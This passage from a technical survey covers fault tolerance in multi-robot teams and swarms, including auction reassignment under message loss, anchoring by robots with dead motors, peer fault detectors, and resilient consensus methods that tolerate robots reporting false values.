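| No fault introduced | 121 | 21.0 |
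| Partial failure | 140 | 22.0 |
| 20% of messages lost | 140 | 24.0 |
| 40% lost | 153 | 24.7 |
| 60% lost | 162 | 25.3 |
| 80% lost | 151 | 22.3 |
| 100% lost | 159 | 21.0 |

Some averages exceed 23 because two robots visited the same place. If robot A sells a task to robot B and B's acknowledgement is lost, A cannot tell whether B has accepted, so both keep the task. This happened less often at very high loss rates, because most sales failed before that stage. Part of the extra distance also comes from completing more visits, since the team left two places unvisited on average even when the researchers introduced no fault.

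The robots in the last row still relied on some communication, because they started with a good division of the work from an earlier auction. The operator's trader, a program that sells tasks on the operator's behalf, held that auction. Dias and colleagues expected a random starting division to give worse results.

They tested complete failures separately, with three robots and seven tasks. When they switched off two robots during the mission, the third finished all the remaining tasks. In another run, they restarted one of the two dead robots at its base, and it shared the last five tasks with the robot that was still running. The operator's trader waited about 100 seconds before reassigning a dead robot's tasks. A shorter wait would have caused more repeated work after temporary radio failures, because the robots could detect one another only by radio.

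If only the operator's trader has the full list of tasks and it loses contact with all the robots, a robot may then die without anyone knowing that its tasks are unfinished. Dias and colleagues suggest giving every robot the full list, as ALLIANCE does. The surviving robots could then take over the unfinished tasks, though they might also repeat tasks that a robot out of contact had already completed.

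The researchers disabled recovery from robot deaths during the tests with lost messages, so the experiments did not combine the two faults. With recovery enabled, they expected more duplicated work at high loss rates, because robots would wrongly treat teammates as dead when their messages were lost.

### Why the cause is hard to find

Takeover methods often react to symptoms, and the same symptom can have several causes. *Fault Detection and Diagnosis in Multi-Robot Systems* (Khalastchi and Kalech, 2019) describes a team in which one robot is idle while two others search the same area and get in each other's way. The plan may have assigned the area twice, the idle robot may have falsely reported that it was busy, or the two searching robots may have lost contact. If the plan is at fault, replacing one of the robots would not fix the problem.

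Robots also have less reliable information than software agents. Their sensors are noisy, their surroundings change, and basic work such as processing camera images uses much of their limited computing power. If a robot's wheel counter shows no movement, the robot cannot tell from that reading alone whether it has stopped or the counter has broken. A teammate that sees the robot moving could determine that the counter has broken.

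Monitoring each robot separately can miss faults in how the robots interact. Khalastchi and Kalech describe an experiment by Li and Parker in which robots pushed a box together while the researchers introduced communication faults. Monitoring all the robots' sensor data as one system detected more faults than monitoring each robot alone. But after detecting a fault this way, the system must still identify which robot to replace.

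### Giving a doubtful robot less work

The progress monitor that Cline and colleagues built in 2026 does not distinguish between most of these causes. It checks only whether a robot is completing its task at the expected rate, so it can monitor robots with different motors and sensors. The allocator gives a suspect robot lower priority before excluding it.

In one simulated test, with ten measurements per second, a robot's progress measurements became noisier at step 25. The monitor declared a fault at step 36, 1.1 seconds later. Another robot then switched to the faulty robot's task, and an idle robot took over the task that robot had left. In another test, a wheel-slip fault began at step 20, and the monitor detected it at step 28. This time the idle robot replaced the faulty one directly. The team completed all three tasks in both tests.

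The monitor often missed small faults. Measurement noise normally had a standard deviation of 0.0070. The monitor detected an increase to 0.0094 in 47 percent of trials, to 0.0098 in 80 percent, and to 0.0110 in all of them. For wheel slip, detection rose from 42 percent at a bias of 0.032 to 96 percent at 0.040. If a robot stopped moving, the monitor detected it within four steps.

These results suggest that the method detects large, single faults quickly. Both reassignments relied on a spare robot, so they don't show how well the method works when every robot is already busy. Cline and colleagues conclude that reducing a suspect robot's work preserves coverage better than excluding it immediately, but their results tables don't include that comparison. They leave tests with several simultaneous faults and with real robots to future work.

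### Teams that learn to work together

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, agents learn by trial and error which actions earn the group a high reward. Each agent learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions based on what it observes. Agents trained together adapt to one another's habits. For example, a robot may learn never to check the north wing of a building because its teammate has always covered it. If that teammate stops working, the robot faces a situation that never occurred in training, and its policy may not lead it to take over.

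Suppose two robots can inspect a building in 20 minutes if each keeps to its own half, or in 21 minutes if they also check each other's progress. If neither robot ever fails in training, the 20-minute method earns the higher reward. If checking saves the equivalent of 20 minutes whenever a teammate fails, it is worth the extra minute only if a failure occurs in more than 5 percent of missions.

Training with simulated failures can therefore teach agents to cover for one another, but the result depends on which failures the designers include and how often. If they make a teammate fail in 30 percent of training missions when the real rate is 1 percent, the robots will spend a minute on every mission to save an average of 12 seconds. Agents trained only with teammates that stop also get no practice with one that keeps moving and reports false progress.

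In adversarial training, a program searches for the teammate behaviour that does the most harm. This can reveal weaknesses that random failures would rarely expose. But if the simulated adversary is too powerful, the safest policy may be to ignore teammates, which loses the benefit of working as a team.

L-ALLIANCE limits this risk by learning much less. Experience changes how long a robot waits and which tasks it prefers, but not the takeover rule. A robot that has never seen a teammate fail will still become impatient when a task remains undone. A fully learned policy could use a similar rule as a backup, though the designers would have to decide when the rule overrides the policy.

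### Slow takeover or constant swapping

A short wait limits the time lost to a real failure but takes more work away from robots that are merely slow. Suppose a healthy robot's inspection times are normally distributed, with a mean of 16 minutes and a standard deviation of 4 minutes. Under L-ALLIANCE's rule, an idle teammate that is equally fast would wait 20 minutes before taking over, and would interrupt about 16 percent of healthy attempts. Waiting 24 minutes would reduce this to about 2 percent but delay each takeover after a real failure by another 4 minutes.

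If each needless takeover wastes 5 minutes, the longer wait is better unless more than about 15 percent of attempts really stall. The best wait also depends on the task. Two robots pushing a box need each other almost continuously, so a pause of 5 to 8 seconds is noticeable. Robots visiting separate places can keep working through TraderBots' 100-second delay.

Robots that repeatedly swap a task may never finish it. In the earlier ALLIANCE example, a robot yields after 15 minutes if a teammate has taken over. If a job takes 25 minutes and each new robot has to start from the beginning, two healthy robots could pass it back and forth indefinitely. Parker's proof excludes this case by requiring every attempt to reduce the remaining work. Saving partial results, such as the list of rooms already inspected, means much less work is repeated after a handover.

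The penalty that Cline and colleagues place on reassignment also discourages needless swapping, but it can leave a repaired robot without work. Suppose a task costs 10 units with robot A and 12 with robot B, and moving it costs 6. If A becomes suspect and its cost rises by 5, A keeps the task, because keeping it there costs 15 and moving it to B costs 18. If a confirmed fault adds 100 to A's cost, the task moves to B. Once A is healthy again, B still keeps the task, because returning it would cost 16 and leaving it with B costs 12.

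Taking over a failed robot's task can cause another failure. Khalastchi and Kalech cite work by Stancliff and colleagues, who argue that plans should allow for robot failures in advance, partly because healthy robots can fail when they take on too much extra work. In the Stancliff study, planning ahead produced substantially better results than replanning after each failure. The inspection robots could, for example, keep enough battery charge in reserve to finish a teammate's wing, even though they would not need it on most days.

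## Robot swarms and partly failed robots (from 2004)

In ALLIANCE and the auction systems, each robot has a specific task, which a teammate can take over. Robot swarms have no assigned tasks. Many near-identical robots follow the same simple rules, each reacting only to what it senses nearby, and their interactions produce useful group behaviour. Because any robot can replace any other, researchers widely expected swarms to tolerate failures without special provisions.

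### The case for built-in robustness

Şahin (2005), in *Swarm Robotics*, written for a 2004 workshop, called a swarm robust if it keeps operating, perhaps less well, when individuals fail or the surroundings change. The model was the ant colony, which is hard to eradicate. Şahin gave four reasons to expect robot swarms to be robust too. Another robot can make up for a lost one. No part of the swarm directs the rest, so destroying one part doesn't stop the others. Simple robots are less likely to break down than a complex one. And many robots sensing the same surroundings get a clearer signal than one does, because random errors partly cancel out.

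These reasons work best when a failed robot simply drops out. They offer little protection against one that keeps influencing its neighbours.

*Safety in Numbers* (Winfield and Nembrini, 2005) applied a failure mode and effect analysis to a robot swarm. In this method, engineers list each component's possible faults and work out how each would affect the whole system. The robots used short-range radio to stay together, moved towards a beacon and surrounded it, as marine robots might surround an oil spill. The analysis covered the effects of six kinds of fault on five group behaviours. Of the 30 combinations, 15 had no effect on the swarm, 9 had minor effects and 6 had serious effects.

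In all six serious cases, a robot could no longer move but still communicated, and it held its neighbours back because they tried to stay connected to it. Total breakdown harmed the swarm least, although it was the worst fault for the robot itself.

Winfield and Nembrini also gave a simple formula for the effect of swarm size. Suppose that each robot has a probability *p*₁ of losing only its motors and *p*₆ of failing completely. If a single robot with dead motors is enough to stop the swarm, and complete failures stop it only when they affect every robot, the probability that a swarm of *N* robots works is

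(1 − *p*₁)^*N* − *p*₆^*N*

With *p*₁ = 0.001 and *p*₆ = 0.1, this is highest for three or four robots, at about 0.996, and falls to about 0.90 for a hundred, because each extra robot is a spare that could also hold the others back. Even so, Winfield and Nembrini concluded that swarms deserve to be called robust, and that much of this robustness "comes for free".

### How one robot can anchor a group

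Bjerknes and Winfield, in *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, were less optimistic after testing the problem on real robots. They used ten e-pucks, small two-wheeled robots about 7.5 cm across, which had to move as a group to an infrared beacon. No robot could find the beacon alone, because its sensor registered only whether the beacon's light reached it. Robots at the back of the group were in the shadow of those in front. Each followed three rules:

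1. Turn away from any neighbour that comes too close.
2. Keep a slightly larger distance when lit by the beacon than when in shadow.
3. After 2.5 seconds without having to avoid anything, turn towards the centre of the group, estimated from the infrared signals that the other robots emit.

The second rule makes the front of the group edge forward, and the third makes the rest follow. The group moved at about 12 cm a minute and needed at least five working robots to move.

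A robot that loses all power stops emitting signals, and the others steer around it as they would around a box. If only its motors fail, it keeps signalling, so its neighbours still count it when they estimate the centre of the group and keep turning back towards the failed robot. The group can move away only when its drift towards the beacon overcomes this attraction.

The researchers induced these failures and measured how long the group took to break free, running each condition ten times. The baseline is the time a group would need to leave the failed robot behind if the failure didn't slow the group down.

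| Condition | Mean time to break free (s) | Standard deviation (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 328 | 174 |
| One dead robot | 387 | 132 |
| Two dead robots | 453 | 172 |
| One robot with dead motors and live signals | 879 | 417 |
| Two robots with dead motors and live signals | 1,279 | Only 6 of 10 runs succeeded |

One dead robot added about a minute, which is small compared with the variation between runs. One robot with dead motors added more than nine minutes. With two such robots, the group broke down completely in four of the ten runs. In the other six, up to three healthy robots stayed behind with the failed ones.

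### Why adding robots can make a swarm less reliable

To estimate what would happen in larger groups, Bjerknes and Winfield started from a standard model in reliability engineering. A *k*-out-of-*N* system works as long as at least *k* of its *N* parts do. If robots fail independently, after an average time *M*, each is still working at time *t* with probability *p* = *e*^(−*t*/*M*). The probability that at least *k* are working is the sum, for every *i* from *k* to *N*, of

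C(*N*, *i*) × *p*^*i* × (1 − *p*)^(*N* − *i*)

where C(*N*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* robots out of *N*. They set *M* to eight hours, a figure from Carlson and Murphy's records of 13 robots over two years. With ten robots of which five must work, reliability is above 0.99 after 100 minutes but only about 0.71 after 300.

This version of the model leaves out anchoring. It also suggests that adding spare robots always helps, as long as the number needed stays at five. To include anchoring, Bjerknes and Winfield worked out how the time to break free depends on the size of the swarm:

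1. Larger swarms of this kind move more slowly. Their speed is proportional to 1/√*N*.
2. They are also wider, with a diameter proportional to √*N*.
3. A robot may fail anywhere in the group, so on average the group must travel half its diameter to leave that robot behind.
4. Dividing this distance by the speed gives a time proportional to √*N* × √*N*, or *N*.

Ten robots took 879 seconds to escape from one with dead motors. If escape time is proportional to swarm size, *N* robots should take 87.9 × *N* seconds. Ten robots always coped with one such failure but often couldn't cope with two, so Bjerknes and Winfield assumed that at least 90 percent of the robots must work. The swarm's reliability is then the probability that no more than 10 percent of its robots fail during one escape.

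| Robots | Time to break free (minutes) | Failures tolerated | Average number of failures in that time | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14.7 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.97 |
| 20 | 29.3 | 2 | 1.2 | 0.89 |
| 40 | 58.6 | 4 | 4.6 | 0.51 |

Doubling the swarm doubles the number of failures it can tolerate but roughly quadruples the expected number, because twice as many robots are at risk for twice as long. With more reliable robots, a swarm can grow larger before this becomes a problem. If each robot lasts 24 hours on average instead of eight, the largest swarm with a reliability of 0.9 grows from about 20 robots to about 70.

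The exact figures are uncertain because all the fault trials used ten robots and one task. The 90 percent rule affects the figures most. If a swarm of 40 could tolerate 20 percent failures with the same escape time, its reliability would be about 0.97 instead of 0.51, although more anchors would probably lengthen the escape. The calculation also assumes that every failure is the harmful kind, in which a robot's motors stop but it keeps signalling. The eight-hour average comes from other robots and includes more than motor failures.

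Bjerknes and Winfield apply the *k*-out-of-*N* approach only to tasks that depend on robots working together. If each robot can do the whole job alone and extra robots only speed it up, a motionless robot need not hold back the others. They also argue that a single counterexample refutes the general claim that swarms are robust and scalable. In the trials, one robot did hold back nine others, which is a counterexample to robustness. The claim about larger swarms is still based on calculation.

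They concluded that swarms need something like an immune system, with robots that detect failed neighbours and respond to them.

### Watching for a missing flash

A robot can test some of its own parts, but a dead battery or a frozen program also stops the test. In *From Fireflies to Fault-Tolerant Swarms of Robots*, Christensen, O'Grady and Dorigo (2009) therefore had robots watch one another. Each robot regularly flashes its lights and adjusts its timing to the flashes it sees nearby, as some fireflies do. Once the group flashes in unison, a robot that stays dark is easy to spot. The flashes serve as a heartbeat signal that needs no central monitor.

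Millard (2016) reports in *Exogenous Fault Detection in Swarm Robotic Systems* that working robots then drove to the dark robot and gripped it to simulate a repair, and after 15 seconds it resumed normal operation. Christensen and colleagues found that the robots detected failures correctly and in good time, and that a group with this simulated ability to repair its members could survive fairly high failure rates.

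The method detects dead robots, but these did little harm in the beacon trials. A robot with broken motors can hold the group in place while still flashing in time with the others.

### Comparing a neighbour with a simulation of it

Millard's own method checks whether a neighbour moves as it should. Every robot carries a simulator and a copy of the control program that all the robots run:

1. The observing robot records a neighbour's position, heading and reported internal state, and then the movements of the robots around it.
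2. At the end of a set period, it simulates the neighbour several times from the recorded starting point while replaying the other robots' movements.
3. The simulated end positions mark out the region where a healthy robot would probably be. If the neighbour is outside this region, the observer classifies it as faulty.

An earlier version predicted the neighbour's future path, but a healthy robot could leave that path after an unforeseen encounter. Replaying the recent past instead removes much of that uncertainty.

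Millard tested the method on ten simulated e-pucks that were trying to stay together, with 100 runs for each type of fault. The table gives the median share of checks on a faulty robot that correctly classified it as faulty.

| Fault | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| Motors dead | 0.99 |
| Robot veers to one side | 0.99 |
| Corrupted messages | 0.97 |
| Power cuts out at times | 0.95 |
| Control program sometimes changes state at random | 0.93 |
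| All sensing of neighbours lost | 0.80 |
| A quarter of the sensing field lost | 0.56 |

The method almost always detected the anchoring fault that the flashing lights miss. It did worst with a robot that had lost part of its sensing field, because such a robot often moves just as a healthy one would. A robot that cannot sense its neighbours also fails to report them, so the observer may leave them out of the simulation, which then predicts the faulty behaviour as if it were normal. Corrupted messages did not change how the robot moved, but they made it look faulty because they gave the simulation a false starting state and so led to wrong predictions.

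The median detection rate stayed at 0.9 or higher even when six of the ten robots had faults. Every robot has to simulate its neighbours repeatedly, which takes a lot of computing, so Millard tested swarms of no more than 25 robots. The observer also needs an accurate model of normal behaviour. If a wet floor made every robot slip and the simulator assumed a dry one, healthy robots would end up outside the predicted region.

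### When unusual behaviour is healthy

A swarm can avoid the need for such a model by learning what is normal from the robots themselves. Tarapore, Christensen and Timmis (2017), in *Generic, scalable and decentralized fault detection for robot swarms*, reduce each robot's behaviour to six yes-or-no features. One is whether it has moved more than 15 percent of the distance it could have covered in the last ten seconds. Others record whether it has had close neighbours and whether it changes direction when they are near. The method has four steps:

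1. Robots observe their neighbours, exchange the results and take a majority vote on each feature.
2. Each robot classifies the behaviour patterns around it as normal or abnormal ten times a second.
3. After nine seconds, it judges a neighbour abnormal if most of its classifications in that time were "abnormal".
4. The robots spend one second exchanging these judgements. Once a robot has received more than five votes on a neighbour, it records the majority verdict and passes it on.

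The classifier in the second step imitates part of the immune system, which attacks rare foreign cells but tolerates the body's own abundant ones. Each observed pattern stimulates two simulated cell populations, one that attacks and one that suppresses attacks. When many robots show the same pattern, the suppressing cells dominate and the robot accepts the pattern as normal. When few robots show it, the attacking cells dominate and the robot treats it as abnormal. Similar patterns stimulate some of the same cells, so the robot may still accept a small deviation from common behaviour as normal.

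The tests used 20 simulated e-puck robots, one of them faulty. The swarm gathered, spread out, flocked or moved towards a landmark. It recognized motor faults and the more disruptive proximity sensor faults for 89 percent of the time on average. The figure was 55 percent when the front proximity sensors never registered an obstacle, and 32 percent when the sensor that locates neighbours gave random errors.

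Some of these missed faults were dormant. Robots that were spreading out did not use the sensor that locates neighbours, so breaking it had no effect. In other runs, healthy robots masked the fault by moving out of the way of a robot that could not see them, so the detector found nothing unusual.

When all 20 robots were healthy, the swarm classified them as normal 97 to 99 percent of the time on average. Most of the large errors came from two flocking runs. The other robots had begun flocking within 30 seconds, but one to five robots wandered for 40 to 120 seconds before they met the flock, and the swarm classified them as faulty. Tarapore and colleagues point out that these robots were behaving abnormally, though because of unlucky starting positions rather than a fault.

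Even a low error rate can produce mostly false alarms, because healthy robots are much more common than faulty ones. Suppose the swarm recognizes a faulty robot 89 percent of the time and wrongly flags each healthy one 2 percent of the time. If one of the 20 robots is always faulty, about 30 percent of the flagged robots are healthy. If a fault is present only 5 percent of the time, about 90 percent of the flagged robots are healthy.

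The inspection team from the first section would face the same difficulty. If three robots drive through their wings while the fourth waits at a locked door, the fourth looks abnormal even though it is right to wait. Longer observation would help if the door soon opened. In the swarm tests, as with heartbeats, observing for longer always reduced false alarms but delayed detection.

A detector that learns from the majority can also make the opposite mistake. Millard notes that if most of a robot's neighbours are faulty, the detector treats their behaviour as normal. If a faulty software update made 15 of 20 robots drive in circles, the detector could flag the five healthy robots as abnormal. This kind of common-cause failure is easier to detect by simulation, provided the simulator does not use the faulty update too.

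Tarapore and colleagues showed that the standard can adapt. When they made all the robots switch behaviours and then switch back, false alarms averaged no more than 1 percent, whether the robots switched together or 25 seconds apart. When they removed the only source of material from a foraging task, false alarms rose to 3 percent while the robots adjusted.

### Making false reports expensive

A robot can also move normally but report false data. Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo (2023), in *Robot Swarms Neutralize Harmful Byzantine Robots Using a Blockchain-Based Token Economy*, address this with a blockchain, a record that many computers copy and extend by common rules so that no single member can secretly rewrite it. The tokens recorded in it work like a budget for taking part.

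Suppose each robot starts with ten tokens and must deposit two with every report. The shared program returns the deposit if the report is close to the result the swarm accepts, and divides forfeited deposits among the robots whose reports it accepted. A robot whose reports are always false can send only five before it runs out of tokens, so it cannot outvote the others by sending hundreds.

A rule like this limits the damage from false reports without requiring anyone to find out why a robot sends them. Like other majority methods, however, it can penalize a correct report that most robots contradict. If one robot has found the only leaking pipe in a building and the rest report that everything is dry, the robot that found the leak could lose its deposit. A broken robot can also still block a corridor after it loses its tokens.

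### Maintenance before failure

Once a swarm has identified a faulty robot, the simplest response is to shut it down where it stands. This prevents anchoring in the beacon task, because the robot stops signalling. But in O'Keeffe's *Anticipating Degradation* (2025), which simulated robots collecting material in a 10-metre-square arena, shut-down robots blocked corridors and sometimes stopped the work altogether. They also formed clusters in open space, because working robots had to go around a shut-down robot, which kept them near it for longer and made them more likely to fail there too.

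O'Keeffe instead had robots return to base for maintenance while they could still drive. The simulated motors and sensors wore out gradually, from a condition of 1 (perfect) towards 0. At a condition of 0.7 a motor still gave about 88 percent of full speed, but at 0.3 it gave about 12 percent. With a perfect detector, returning worked best when robots left for the base at a condition between 0.6 and 0.8. Robots that left later worked slowly and had trouble getting back, while those that left earlier spent too much time on maintenance.

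Shutting robots down worked best when their condition had fallen lower, to between about 0.3 and 0.6. Shutting them down earlier left more abandoned robots in the way, even though a replacement started from the base each time.

O'Keeffe then replaced the perfect detector with one that compares robots with one another and with about a hundred known fault patterns for each type of hardware. In ten of the eleven set-ups compared, swarms using this detector collected 64 to 950 percent more material when faulty robots returned for maintenance than when they were shut down. Much of this advantage came from the detector's timing, because it typically detected motor wear at a condition of 0.63, which is a suitable point for returning to base but too early for shutting down.

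A stricter test compares the same results with shutdown at its best setting and with a perfect detector. In those ten set-ups, the difference ranged from 16 percent less material to 50 percent more, and in six of them it was no more than 6 percent either way. Returning for maintenance therefore performed about as well in most cases, and it also allows the robots to be used again.

The exception was a team of five robots that had to stay within range of one another to know their positions. This team collected 60 percent less material when robots returned for maintenance than when they were shut down, even with the practical detector used in both cases. Five robots were too few to cover the arena and often got stuck at the limit of their range. A replacement starting from the base could still use the stuck robots' network to collect some material before it also got stuck.

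These simulations sped up wear, so at the average rate a part fell from perfect condition to 0.7 in about six minutes. O'Keeffe also assumed that every robot that reached the base could go straight back to work or be replaced. With slower wear, robots would interrupt their work less often, but real repairs could keep them away for longer.

The experiments also support the distinction between working together and working in parallel. In the open arena, when every robot knew its own position, motor failures in six of the ten robots did not reduce how much each healthy robot collected. When robots needed one another to find their positions, sensor failures in six of the ten halved that amount.

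### Pushing a dead robot aside

In *Fault-Tolerant Multi-Robot Coordination with Limited Sensing within Confined Environments* (Aina, Bagheri and Goldman, 2025), robots pushed aside any robot that had failed without warning and could not drive back to base. The robots dug magnetic pellets from the end of a narrow tunnel and carried them to the entrance. They could not communicate, but touch sensors let them distinguish a robot from a wall.

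Each robot keeps a map of where in the tunnel it has touched robots and walls, and old contacts gradually fade from it. Contacts with moving robots are spread along the tunnel, while a dead robot causes many in one place. When the robot touches another, it adds up the scores for the stretch of tunnel it occupies, *r* for robot contacts and *w* for wall contacts. It then estimates the probability that the other robot is dead as

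*e*^*r* / (*e*^*r* + *e*^*w*)

If *r* is 3 and *w* is 1, this is about 0.88. On the way out of the tunnel, the robot pushes with this probability and stops if pushing has no effect within a set time. On the way in, it goes around the obstacle or turns back, because pushing would move the dead robot further in.

The researchers placed a switched-off robot across the middle of the tunnel and let three others dig for 30 minutes. Robots that deliberately pushed the switched-off robot collected nearly twice as many pellets as those that only tried to get past it or gave up. In two of three trials, they left it less in the way. Robots that didn't push it deliberately sometimes pushed it deeper into the tunnel by accident.

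The difference is large, but each method had only three trials, all with the dead robot starting in the same place. Aina and colleagues expect the method to work poorly when a robot fails at the dead end where the others dig, or when the tunnel is crowded. In a traffic jam, a healthy robot could also collect enough contacts to seem dead. The others would then push it towards the entrance, but it could drive back in, so a false alarm would do less harm than in a system that shuts robots down.

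## Shared estimates and formations with false values (from 2011)

Unlike the robots in the tunnel, which did not need to agree on anything, robots that travel in formation need a common heading and speed, and teams that pool their measurements need a common estimate. These values are numbers on a continuous scale, so a group can approach agreement gradually, without the exact agreement that the Byzantine generals needed.

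In averaging consensus, each robot repeatedly replaces its value with the average of its own and its neighbours' values. Its neighbours are the robots whose messages it receives. If the links connect the whole group and every robot follows the rule, all the values converge. No robot needs to know how large the group is or who else belongs to it.

Chamanbaz, Mateo and colleagues tested this on ten small wheeled robots in *Swarm-Enabling Technology for Multi-Robot Systems* (2017). The robots started with random headings and soon agreed on one. After 22 seconds, one robot stopped averaging and kept to its own heading, and the other nine turned to match it.

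An example with four robots that all exchange headings shows why. Three are healthy and start at 8, 10 and 12 degrees, while the fourth has a jammed compass and always reports 50. After one round of averaging, the healthy robots are all at 20 degrees. Each further round closes a quarter of the remaining gap, so after ten rounds they are at about 48. In any connected network, the healthy robot furthest from 50 has no neighbour further away, so averaging never moves it away from 50 and eventually moves it closer. The jammed robot's reading never changes, so the values settle only when they are all 50.

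Designers sometimes want this effect. *Resilient Consensus via Voronoi Communication Graphs* (Saulnier, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) points out that it allows a robot with special information to guide a flock. But a broken robot can guide the flock just as well.

### Dropping the extreme values

Researchers in the 1980s had already proposed discarding the highest and lowest values before averaging, but for groups in which every member hears every other. In 2011, LeBlanc and Koutsoukos, in *Consensus in Networked Multi-Agent Systems with Adversaries*, observed that few people had studied how networked agents could reach consensus despite intruders. LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, then worked out when discarding extremes succeeds in networks with fewer links. Their rule is called W-MSR, for Weighted Mean-Subsequence-Reduced. The designer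 chooses a number *F*, the most faulty neighbours that an agent should be able to withstand, and at each step every agent does the following:

1. It collects its neighbours' values and sorts them.
2. Among the values above its own, it drops the *F* highest, or all of them if there are fewer than *F*. It does the same with the lowest values below its own.
3. It averages the remaining values with its own.

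For example, five robots estimate the pressure in a tank, and *F* is 1. One robot's own value is 10, and its neighbours report 9, 11, 12 and 100. It drops the highest value above its own, 100, and the lowest value below its own, 9, then averages 10, 11 and 12 to get 11. The plain average of all five values would be 28.4.

The robot also dropped the reasonable value 9, because it can't identify the faulty neighbour. But it never drops its own value, as robots using the earlier methods could.

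If a healthy agent never has more than *F* faulty neighbours, its value stays within the range of the healthy agents' starting values, in any network. A false value above that range could survive the filter only if the agent had dropped *F* other values at least as high. Those would also have to be false, so the agent would need *F* + 1 faulty neighbours.

A faulty agent can still influence where in the range the group ends up. LeBlanc and colleagues simulated 14 agents, one of them faulty. The healthy agents started with values between 0 and 1. Under plain averaging, the faulty agent drove the others out of this range. W-MSR prevented this, but the faulty agent could have brought the group to a value between 0 and 1 by holding that value constant.

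### Why counting links is not enough

The agents have to agree as well as stay in a safe range. Whether they agree depends on the topology, as an example from the 2013 paper shows. Eight robots form two groups of four. Each robot has links to the other three in its group and to two in the other group, which makes 20 links out of a possible 28. All the robots are healthy, *F* is 2, and one group starts at 10 while the other starts at 20. Every robot in the first group receives three 10s and two 20s, and drops both 20s as extreme. The second group drops the 10s in the same way, so no value ever changes.

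Cutting this network in two would require removing five robots, so it is well connected by the usual measure. That connectivity is enough to tolerate two faulty robots if the algorithm can use knowledge of the whole network, for instance by relaying messages along separate paths. W-MSR uses only what an agent hears from its direct neighbours, so some agent must have enough neighbours outside its own group.

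LeBlanc and colleagues therefore call a network *r*-robust if, for any two non-overlapping groups of agents, at least one group contains an agent with *r* or more neighbours outside that group. The network above is not 3-robust, because each robot in the two groups of four has only two neighbours outside its own group.

A network with fewer links can do better. Suppose five central robots are all linked to one another, and three outer robots, A, B and C, are each linked to any three of the central ones. This network has 19 links and is 3-robust. If one of the two groups has no central robot, each of its members has three neighbours outside it. If both groups have central robots, one group has at most two, and each of these has at least three central neighbours outside the group. When all eight robots are healthy and *F* is 2, they now reach agreement, because a robot with three outside neighbours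 whose values lie on the same side of its own can drop only two of those values.

Two faulty robots can still block agreement here. The central robots are numbered 1 to 5. Robot A is linked to 1, 2 and 3, and robot B is linked to 3, 4 and 5. Robot 1 is faulty and always reports 10, A's starting value. Robot 5 is faulty and always reports 20, B's starting value. The other robots start with values in between. A drops the higher values from robots 2 and 3, keeps the 10 from robot 1, and stays at 10 forever. B likewise stays at 20.

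The cure is to require several well-connected agents instead of one. In an (*r*, *s*)-robust network, for any two non-overlapping groups, at least one of these statements is true:

- Every agent in one of the groups has *r* or more neighbours outside it.
- The two groups together contain at least *s* agents with *r* or more neighbours outside their own group.

The 19-link network is not (3, 3)-robust. If robots A and 1 form one group and robots B and 5 the other, only robots 1 and 5 have at least three neighbours outside their own group. Linking each outer robot to all five central ones makes the network (3, 3)-robust and raises the total to 25 links.

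### Which network withstands which faults

LeBlanc and colleagues call an agent "malicious" if it breaks the averaging rule but, unlike a Byzantine agent, always sends every neighbour the same value. The term also covers accidental faults such as the jammed compass. This definition suits robots that broadcast by radio or watch one another move, because all of a robot's neighbours then receive the same information.

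| Faulty agents | Largest number | Condition for agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | *F* in the whole network | (*F* + 1, *F* + 1)-robust: necessary and sufficient |
| Malicious | *F* among the neighbours of any healthy agent | (2*F* + 1)-robust: sufficient; (*F* + 1)-robust: necessary |
| Byzantine | Either of these limits | The healthy agents alone form an (*F* + 1)-robust network: necessary and sufficient |

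Designers don't know in advance which agents will be healthy, so for Byzantine faults they can make the whole network (2*F* + 1)-robust, which guarantees the condition in the last row. In a fully linked group, that condition means having at least 3*F* + 1 members, the same minimum as for the Byzantine generals. The limit per neighbourhood suits large groups because the total number of faulty agents can far exceed *F* as long as they are spread out.

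The network can fail to meet the condition at times, as long as the gaps don't keep getting longer. In a second simulation of the 14 agents, about half the links were missing in nine steps out of ten. The healthy agents still reached agreement, but more slowly.

### What the extra links cost

High robustness can require almost as many links as connecting every pair of agents. Lee and Panagou (2025), in *Minimal Construction of Graphs with Maximum Robustness*, proved the minimum number of links needed for the highest possible levels of robustness. A group of 30 agents has 435 possible links. It needs at least 323 of them for 15-robustness, which is enough to tolerate seven Byzantine neighbours per healthy agent, and at least 428 to withstand 14 malicious agents.

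In simulations of these minimal networks with nine and ten agents, removing a single link stopped the healthy agents from agreeing. Real radio links often fail, so a practical design would need more links than the minimum. When Chamanbaz and colleagues deployed 40 floating buoys, only 66 percent of messages got through between buoys 160 metres apart.

Tolerating fewer faults takes far fewer links. A group can withstand *F* malicious agents anywhere in the network only if each agent has at least 2*F* neighbours. A group of 30 therefore needs at least 30 links for one malicious agent and 150 for five, though meeting this minimum doesn't guarantee that the network is robust.

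Checking a given network is also hard. A network of 30 agents has about 100 trillion pairs of groups to compare, and no known method is fast for every large network. A moving team would have to repeat the check as its links change. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control Systems* (2022) describes the stricter network condition as the trade-off for an algorithm that is simple to run.

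A team can avoid the check by using a pattern of links that is always robust. Saulnier and colleagues divide the area so that each robot's territory contains the points closer to it than to any other robot, as many exploration methods already do. If robots with adjoining territories exchange values, the network is always (2, 2)-robust and can withstand one malicious robot. If each robot also has links to its neighbours' neighbours, the network can withstand two.

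More links can do harm if *F* is too low. In one simulation, two of the 100 robots were malicious but *F* was only 1. With links only between adjoining territories, the healthy robots still agreed on a safe value, probably because none of them had both malicious robots as neighbours. When the additional links were included, the healthy robots converged towards the value of one of the malicious robots.

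Saldaña, Guerrero-Bonilla and Kumar note that increasing connectivity also bunches robots together when their radio range is fixed, which defeats the purpose of a team that should spread out. In *Modular Robot Formation and Routing for Resilient Consensus*, robots instead travel around closed loops, so that they meet different neighbours at regular intervals. This reduces the radio range they need, but the results so far come from simulations.

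### Flocking with a false heading

The network connecting a flock of robots changes as they move, so *Resilient Flocking for Mobile Robot Teams* (Saulnier, Saldaña and colleagues, 2017) combines W-MSR with control of the robots' positions. The robots use W-MSR to agree on a direction, while a second controller keeps a measure of the network's robustness above the level that guarantees agreement. In simulations, the healthy robots' common direction stayed within the range of their starting directions.

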